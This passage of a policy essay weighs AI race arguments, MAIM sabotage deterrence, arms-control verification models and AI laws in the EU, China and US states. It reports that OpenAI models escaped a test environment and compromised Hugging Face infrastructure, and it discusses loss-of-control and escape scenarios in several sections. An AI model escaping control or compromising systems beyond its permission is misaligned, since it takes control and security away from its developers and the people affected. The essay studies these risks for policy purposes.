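So the realist argument also depends on belief, chiefly belief in a winner's advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The participants were not making real government decisions, but the result is what one would expect if belief in a winner's advantage drives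 the race.

### Whether winning brings dominance

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much a state would gain by getting AGI first. Advocates of racing usually imagine that the winner will have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the advantage may depend on how far ahead the leader is. If AI improves through many levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

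They also doubt that a leader could get that far ahead. Each advance may be harder than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. They put most AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. In a chapter quoted in a book review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the political analyst Mark Leonard expects that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage".

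The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would not dominate other states. Their answer weakens the case for racing but does not show that dominance is impossible, and they acknowledge that their arguments are inconclusive.

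They then try to show what follows for a state's choice. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and lower the value of racing alone because dominance is uncertain. In the layout used earlier, with A's payoff first, this gives:

| After both changes | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

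Racing is still weakly dominant, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that it is no longer the dominant strategy holds only for strict dominance. If B holds back, A gets 3 whatever it does, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never leaves A worse off, so A should race if there is any chance that B will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

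In a footnote, they mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, a possibility the table leaves out. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, A would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. So the table cannot settle the dispute without a judgement about how extinction compares with a rival's dominance, such as the one expressed in the slogan "Better dead than Red". RAND researchers have also modelled the choice facing the United States and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma.

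Their stronger argument is that A's choice affects B's. No rival is certain to race, and a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. If restraint by A brings restraint by B, each gets 3 instead of 1. This is persuasive when rivals watch and respond to each other, but it does little to persuade a government that thinks its rival has already decided. Whether the United States and China really are racing is also disputed.

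### What a race would cost

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races runs three risks. It may lose the race, since at most one side can win. It may provoke a war. Or it may build superintelligence first and lose control of it.

An AI race could lead to war even if no state could disarm a nuclear rival. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, two governments could each believe they were stronger and enter a conflict expecting to win. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might also be quicker to use force in a crisis. The race would make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous too, because so many advanced chips are made there.

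Racing would also use up the time Aschenbrenner hopes to spend on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Testing for dangerous abilities does little good if rivalry keeps developers from stopping when a test finds them. And even if researchers learned to make AI do what its makers want, a dictator could still misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war.

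A realist can accept all of this and still say that the other side will race anyway. Rendall and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that even rivals benefit from each other's safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about preventing that. Such sharing could make a race less dangerous even without an agreement to end it.

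### Sabotage instead of persuasion

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to restrain states through fear of their rivals, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might covertly degrade a training run, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb data centres. The rivals don't have to share the same fear, since a project that escapes control threatens everyone and one that succeeds leaves them at the builder's mercy. If every state expects to be sabotaged, none should attempt to gain dominance this way.

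To keep the scheme stable, states would have to follow rival projects closely enough to recognise a dangerous one, be able to disable it, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. To show that governments consider preventive attacks, they note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, even though America was then far stronger than China.

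The hardest practical problem is knowing when to attack. The RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

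Sabotage may also fail. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even in wartime, states have carried out few cyberattacks with very large effects. That record may be a poor guide now. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Such discoveries would help attackers, but also defenders who made them first. Attacks on large data centres also would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, which may eventually let developers do without such centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could slow AI for a while, which might be valuable, but could not stop it permanently.

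If cyberattacks stopped working, governments would have only missiles left. One might then bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre because it wrongly believed that the rival was training a dangerous system there. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looked harmless, but they think one might if the other's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. According to the PRIO review, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider finds from experiments and war games that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to cause a pre-emptive attack. Her finding is reassuring about accidental war, but it makes a threat based on fear less credible.

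MAIM also depends on persuasion. A government will be deterred only if it thinks its rivals are worried enough about advanced AI to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the main governments would therefore have to believe in MAIM before it could work. These governments could disagree about whether the main danger was extinction or conquest, but they would have to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

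### Preparing for the danger without trying to win

In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should try neither to win the race nor to slow it. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that America could avoid disaster however the technology developed. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

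Mazarr, who proposes something similar, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM reverses this by making the threat of a first strike permanent. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up its own research, watches China's progress closely, and hides, disperses and hardens its data centres. Hiding and protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals can see and disable them.

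The approach requires less of governments than a treaty does. A country can protect its power grid, or prepare for an engineered pandemic, without trusting its rival or believing that AI could cause extinction. RAND researchers argue in another paper that such resilience could become a national advantage as damaging AI incidents grow more common. It might also weaken the case for racing, because a country has less to fear from coming second if it expects to survive it.

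Mazarr's argument depends heavily on superintelligence arriving gradually, as he expects. If it came suddenly, a country might have no time to adapt, and his plan still requires America not to fall decisively behind. Resilience also helps more against a hostile state than against loss of control. Mazarr's programme includes work on controlling AI, but a hardened data centre would equally protect a system that had escaped its makers' control.

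## The view that restraint depends on verification and military value

Aschenbrenner expects a treaty on superintelligence to fail because cheating would bring such a large advantage. Many scholars of arms control instead think agreements depend on how useful a weapon is and whether each side can check the other's compliance without learning too much else about it. On this view, governments may be unable to limit a weapon they fear, or may limit one they don't fear to save money.

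Coe and Vaynman (2019) begin *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with the cost of arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced. States arm to get better terms in their disputes, but they could agree on the same terms without buying the weapons and share the savings. War poses the same puzzle because it destroys wealth the two sides could have divided, but wars are rare while arming is common.

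The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can choose to end the secrecy by opening its factories and bases to inspectors, although it can't easily prove how hard it would fight. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would catch any violation at once, so neither side would need to trust the other or even believe it was peaceful.

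The transparency-security trade-off makes verification difficult. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman use a model to show how this can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In the model, one state may arm, and a second may respond by going to war or by arming in turn. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that much the same holds when both can arm.) The first state decides whether to admit inspectors or to leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites. It will keep an agreement only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

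(*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*) × *L* ≥ *sG* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *L* is the value of the agreement, *G* is the value of the new weapon, and *c* is the cost of the programme. The cheater loses *L* even if the programme succeeds, because the rival then finds out.

Suppose a secret programme costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of a success worth 100. Cheating then has an expected gain of 9. If the agreement is worth 20, the rival needs about a 39 percent chance of detecting the programme to deter it. If success were worth 200, the rival would need a 94 percent chance.

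The level of inspection also has an upper limit. Suppose inspectors able to detect more than 60 percent of violations would learn so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement. In the first case, the two states can settle on any level of inspection between 39 and 60 percent. In the second, they can't reach an agreement, though both would be better off with one.

Without the upper limit on monitoring, Coe and Vaynman find that states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring is perfect, a cheater's rival sees the cheating and responds as fast as it can, so the cheater ends up where it would have been with no agreement. Neither side loses by trying. So a huge prize for cheating, which worries Aschenbrenner, rules out a treaty only if thorough inspection would itself be dangerous. But the result assumes that a state can do only a little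 arming before its rival can react, which might not hold in an intelligence explosion.

The model implies that states will make agreements without inspectors where spies and satellites can see enough to verify compliance. Where they can't, states will agree only if inspectors would expose little beyond what they came to check. Abolishing nuclear weapons would need closer checking than capping them, for the reason Aschenbrenner gives. A ban on producing the material for bombs should be easier to inspect than a ban on assembling them, because production takes a few large plants, while assembly could happen at many military bases. The model also implies that secretive governments will worry more about inspectors than open ones will.

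### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American intelligence could not tell. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections could have settled the matter. They would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was then trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons,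 and the United States invaded in 2003.

The recordings are good evidence that Iraq refused inspections at least partly because it feared inspectors. But Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse without this trade-off, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) therefore needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed them, because aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors had checked German factories after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be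 strict, admitted that this had worked. But Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have seen how far its military stocks had dwindled, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A ban on all motor vehicles, both civilian and military, would have been much easier to check, but at great cost to the economy.

As early as 1951, the CIA warned in a report that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would also reveal more American secrets. When the superpowers began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1980, the missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985, the Americans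 suggested placing inspectors at a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated this whole class of land-based missiles.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off arose in all three, in very different kinds of negotiation, though Coe and Vaynman don't show that it caused all of that spending.

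### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly every weapon has a civilian relative, so they think it explains little to call a technology "dual use". They ask how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. This gives four combinations:

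| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, because checking is easy and reveals little. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go. Examples: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone", in which inspectors must see a great deal and would learn too much. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

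Vaynman and Volpe checked these predictions against 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. States reached agreement on only one technology in the dead zone, biological weapons, and the treaty banning them has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

Long-range missiles are the clearest case in which shared fear was not enough to produce an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both superpowers a reason to manage the nuclear danger, but talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections,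 and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. On either account, the agreement came when checking became easier, years after fear had peaked.

The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, but all three failed, even though both governments recognised that a race to build these weapons could make war more likely. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by then armed forces and businesses used satellites for many purposes. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections of space systems could disclose too much. The last round began in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty. The same rivals, with the same nuclear fears, could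 agree about missiles but not about satellites, which is strong evidence that the technology affected whether they could reach an agreement.

Nuclear power plants are hard to tell from the early stages of a bomb programme, but they are separate from most other military activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal reactor technology, but not that the inspectors would learn about the rest of West Germany's defences. The officials also saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb.

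### Bans that held and bans that failed

States also have to want a limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre and Lamberth (2022) describe governments as weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the social order. Military value matters most. States have mostly given up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

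Gas still had some military value, though, because the threat of it forces soldiers into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. States have largely renounced it anyway, because they dislike the suffering it causes and expect an enemy to reply in kind. Even a small weapon can follow this pattern. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing men they caught with it, although no treaty required the withdrawal and nobody thought the bayonet threatened humanity.

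Explaining a successful ban by the weapon's low military value is circular if the ban is the only evidence that the value was low. To avoid this, historians would have to find out what generals thought of the weapon before their governments gave it up. Sears's theory has the same problem with belief.

### Too early and then too late

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that a technology is hard to regulate both when it is new and after it has spread. At first, nobody knows what it will do, and a few countries have most of it. Those countries want to keep the benefits, while the others want protection from the risks, so governments settle for vague guidelines. Binding treaties become possible later, when the technology has spread and people understand it better. But by then industries, public agencies and the early guidelines are established, so governments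 tend to turn existing practice into law and change little else.

His example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, which has many non-binding decisions and few firm rules. His example of the late stage is nuclear power. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted two treaties, but these covered notification and assistance after an accident, not prevention. A 1994 convention turned voluntary safety standards into law but provided only weak review. This suggests that a disaster may not lead to strict regulation, since governments responded quickly to Chernobyl but changed very little.

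Rabitz's explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe what governments would have agreed to if nuclear power had no history. They may simply have disliked foreign oversight of their reactors. Early agreement is also possible in some cases. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre list several weapons that states banned before anyone relied on them, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space. Armed forces gave up little under those bans, whereas Rabitz is concerned with technologies that some countries badly want.

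### The conditions for restraint

Together, these scholars suggest that restraint is most likely when:

- The weapon offers little that states can't get in another way. A government that gives up a decisive weapon puts its own security at risk. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.
- Each side can detect cheating in time to respond. An agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify it, according to Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*. This doesn't always require inspectors. The CNAS report points to the 1925 ban on using gas in war, which had no formal verification.
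- Checking exposes few other secrets. A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.
- The rule is simple. "No gas" leaves little room for argument. Before the First World War, states had outlawed gas only in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.
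- Armed forces can obey the rule. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to fire from even lightly armed vessels. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint over cities collapsed.
- Each side can retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could answer with gas.
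- Few states have to agree, and none is far ahead. Two superpowers could manage complicated treaties that would have defeated a larger group. But if one country holds most of a technology, it has less reason to accept limits. An article in War on the Rocks observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on an acceptance of parity, which a race for a lasting monopoly in AI might not offer.
- States understand the technology but do not yet depend on it. This period may be short, or may never come. Earlier agreements can help, as the 1997 ban on landmines probably did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

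A treaty can succeed without meeting all of these conditions, but if a weapon is decisive and states can't safely check for it, the other conditions are unlikely to help much.

### Why states seek agreements at all

These conditions explain which agreements states can reach and keep better than they explain why states start negotiating. Vaynman and Volpe hold other factors equal and say that technology alone doesn't determine the outcome. They also accept that the Cuban missile crisis made arms control more desirable. The failed talks of 1964 therefore show that shared fear was not enough, but not that the later agreements would have happened without it.

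The naval treaties are better evidence that states can limit a weapon without believing it threatens humanity. Battleships were central to military power, and governments limited them mainly to avoid the expense of a race. This counts against the strictest version of the persuasion-first view. But the treaties capped navies without abolishing them, and lasted only until the mid-1930s. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to give up superintelligence altogether, and saving money would be a weak motive for that.

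Coe and Vaynman's model can also account for fear. If the government in the earlier example comes to think the new weapon might ruin its owner, and so values success at 50 instead of 100, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating falls from 39 percent to about 11 percent, which spies and satellites might provide. If it values success at 10 or less, cheating no longer has an expected gain, and the rival needs no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman set this last case aside as uninteresting, because nobody needs an agreement to stop a state from doing what it doesn't want to do. But this is the case Tegmark hopes to bring about. The model shows how hard it is to restrain states that want a weapon, but doesn't address whether persuasion could stop them wanting it.

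Beliefs can also affect how dangerous inspection seems. Between the two rounds of the missile talks, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected to inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The Americans had to design the sensor, which they would hardly have done without wanting a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly suggests that states may become more willing to accept burdensome verification of AI as the risks become more pressing.

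Agreements can also end while checking remains possible. The INF Treaty, one of Coe and Vaynman's best examples, later collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) says this removed the two countries' last binding transparency arrangement. Newer hypersonic weapons are harder to monitor, but Vaynman and Volpe still class ordinary long-range missiles among the easiest weapons to control. If they are right, New START probably ended more because of what the two governments wanted than because of what they could verify.

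## The view that regulation can start without belief in catastrophe

A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a rival's agreement or foreign inspections, and it can do so for ordinary reasons. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The state also has AI laws on privacy, deepfakes, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A legislator could vote for all of these measures while rejecting the idea that AI might cause human extinction.

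Some people argue that harms short of catastrophe give governments reason enough to regulate AI. The resulting staff, reporting channels and legal powers, they add, can later be used against larger dangers, much as governments tightened the Montreal Protocol's first limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for preparing early. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will change the world within ten years as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that it is deeply uncertain what the risks will be. An official who accepts this has a reason to build up the state's ability to oversee AI without first deciding whether extinction is likely.

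### Regulating AI as a normal technology

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree on the risk of extinction, because the experts probably never will. Estimates of the risk rest on personal judgement and can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want measures that people with very different beliefs can accept, and that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

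They call their aim resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm. They think nobody should regret requiring developers to be open about their systems, collecting reports of accidents, protecting whistleblowers or hiring more technical experts into government. They are more cautious about encouraging companies to release models openly, because doing so would help defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

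This conflict is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the two camps can simply compromise. Controlling a superintelligence would require governments to concentrate power over AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends, and think concentrated power makes that worse. They reject licences for building powerful models and bans on open ones because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so such limits would need ever harsher enforcement. They therefore don't see ordinary regulation as a first step towards a moratorium.

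Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition between countries has to weaken safety rules, because a country that lets its companies use AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons and met a strong public backlash in many countries. They point out that American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, despite the talk of a race with China.

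Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the use of AI more than its development, and it does not fit the accidents of 2026 well. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the research organisation LawAI, discusses this case and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with serious ones. But OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so it did damage even though nobody had adopted it. The Australian breach also shows that an accident in one country can harm another.

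In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan ask why governments have done so little about resilience. They think a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Resilience avoids these problems, but it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, which the American system makes difficult. The federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. If this account is right, resolving the disagreement about extinction would not be enough to bring about regulation.

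### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its stated purposes are to improve the single market and encourage trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. LawAI explains that legislators first aimed it at AI systems with a specific purpose, and added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Providers of the most capable models must now test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of those risks. A law that began with product safety is therefore already being used to address larger concerns.

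Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's more ordinary duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Rules with familiar purposes are evidently not always easier to bring into force, perhaps because they affect far more businesses.

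China's main rules on chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures of 2023, aim to promote the technology's healthy development while protecting national security and the public interest. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". A separate, non-binding safety framework, which Chinese standards officials published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses the possibility of losing control of AI. The Interim Measures show that a government can burden its own companies during a technological rivalry if it cares enough about another goal, in this case social stability. However, they exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so they do not apply to much of the AI race.

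The United States began its inquiries into AI companies without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its power to enforce a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices that Congress passed in 1938. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Yet the president, Kuang reports, wants to speed up AI because of competition from China. An administration can evidently resist new AI rules for that reason while one of its agencies enforces existing law.

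| Rules | Reason given | Main duties | Can they stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Single market, health, safety and fundamental rights | Checks on high-risk systems; testing and incident reports for the most capable models | They can keep a model off the EU market, but not stop training elsewhere |
| EU code of practice | Compliance with the Act; systemic risks, including loss of control | Signatories assess these risks and proceed only if they judge them acceptable | Only through the company's own judgement |
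| China's Interim Measures | Healthy development, national security and public interest | Security assessment, registration and limits on content | They can block a public service, but exempt unreleased research |
| US consumer law | Protection from unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony on demand | No general power to stop it |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | No |
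| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | No |

### California and New York

California and New York are mixed cases, because their legislators accepted that AI poses some catastrophic risk. The findings at the start of SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention concern that advanced AI could lead to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's findings, in the State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), refer only to "catastrophic risks".

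Both laws define such a risk in the same way. A model must be foreseeably likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
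- evade the control of its developer or user.

A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so legislators had to believe that AI might cause a disaster of a familiar size, though one possible cause, a model escaping control, was unfamiliar. These laws are evidence against the claim that governments must accept the risk of extinction before they regulate, but they can't show that concern about fraud or child safety alone would have led to rules for the most powerful models.

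People who reject the idea of superintelligence could also support these duties. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, and California's also protects whistleblowers. These resemble the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should regret. People with opposite views about extinction can support such a law, provided it doesn't require much more.

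An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law has no such ban. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These are a tenth of the maximum fines in the draft.

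### Why none of these laws would halt a dangerous project

Yudkowsky and Soares could easily answer that a company could obey every American rule in the table and still build a superintelligence. The European rules could shut it out of a large market, but they might not apply to a model it used only inside its own laboratories. SB 53 covers some internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks they find, but it doesn't let the state order them to stop.

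The most promising provision for stopping a project is a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI says its framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. SB 53 obliges large developers to comply with their frameworks, so such a promise can become legally binding. That partly answers Miotti's complaint that companies may set their voluntary policies aside when a competitor behaves worse. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's $1 million fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

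The laws also leave a gap for government projects. The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the American states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. These laws would therefore allow the secret military project that one of Tegmark's readers feared.

Consumer law can occasionally reach the technology itself. In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. But that case depended on the company having misled its customers. A developer that was honest with everyone could build something far more dangerous without breaking the same law. Neither the American bill to ban superintelligence nor the international compact Britain has proposed could rest on consumer protection alone.

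### How rivalry weakens modest rules

Fear of losing a race can also block rules that would barely slow anyone down. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes President Trump's December 2025 executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Kuang reports that by September 2026 Trump was dismissing calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

Companies can use the same competition to argue for a single, modest national standard. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opens by saying that the countries that successfully harness AI will shape the century. As the Institute for Security and Technology explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write the California and New York laws, and a similar Illinois bill, into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules.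 This would extend modest duties to the whole country, but it could also prevent states from passing stricter ones later.

Rivalry does not explain every retreat. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between the sponsors and the technology industry. Neither explanation depends on rivalry with China. Industries lobby against costly rules, and would still do so if every government believed in the danger.

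A country can also have a competitive reason to regulate. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country should care about AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 10 a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents, while its rival starts two years later and gains the same but loses only 3. The first country nets 4 a year and the rival 7, so the rival will have gained more in total before the end of the fifth year. The argument fails, however, if the first country can use its lead to dominate the rival before then.

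### Whether modest rules produce the evidence that persuades

Supporters of modest rules can reply that these rules can come before persuasion, because the reports and inspections they require may eventually convince governments that they need stricter rules. If a company has to disclose its near-disasters, an advocate can show officials a real incident instead of a thought experiment.

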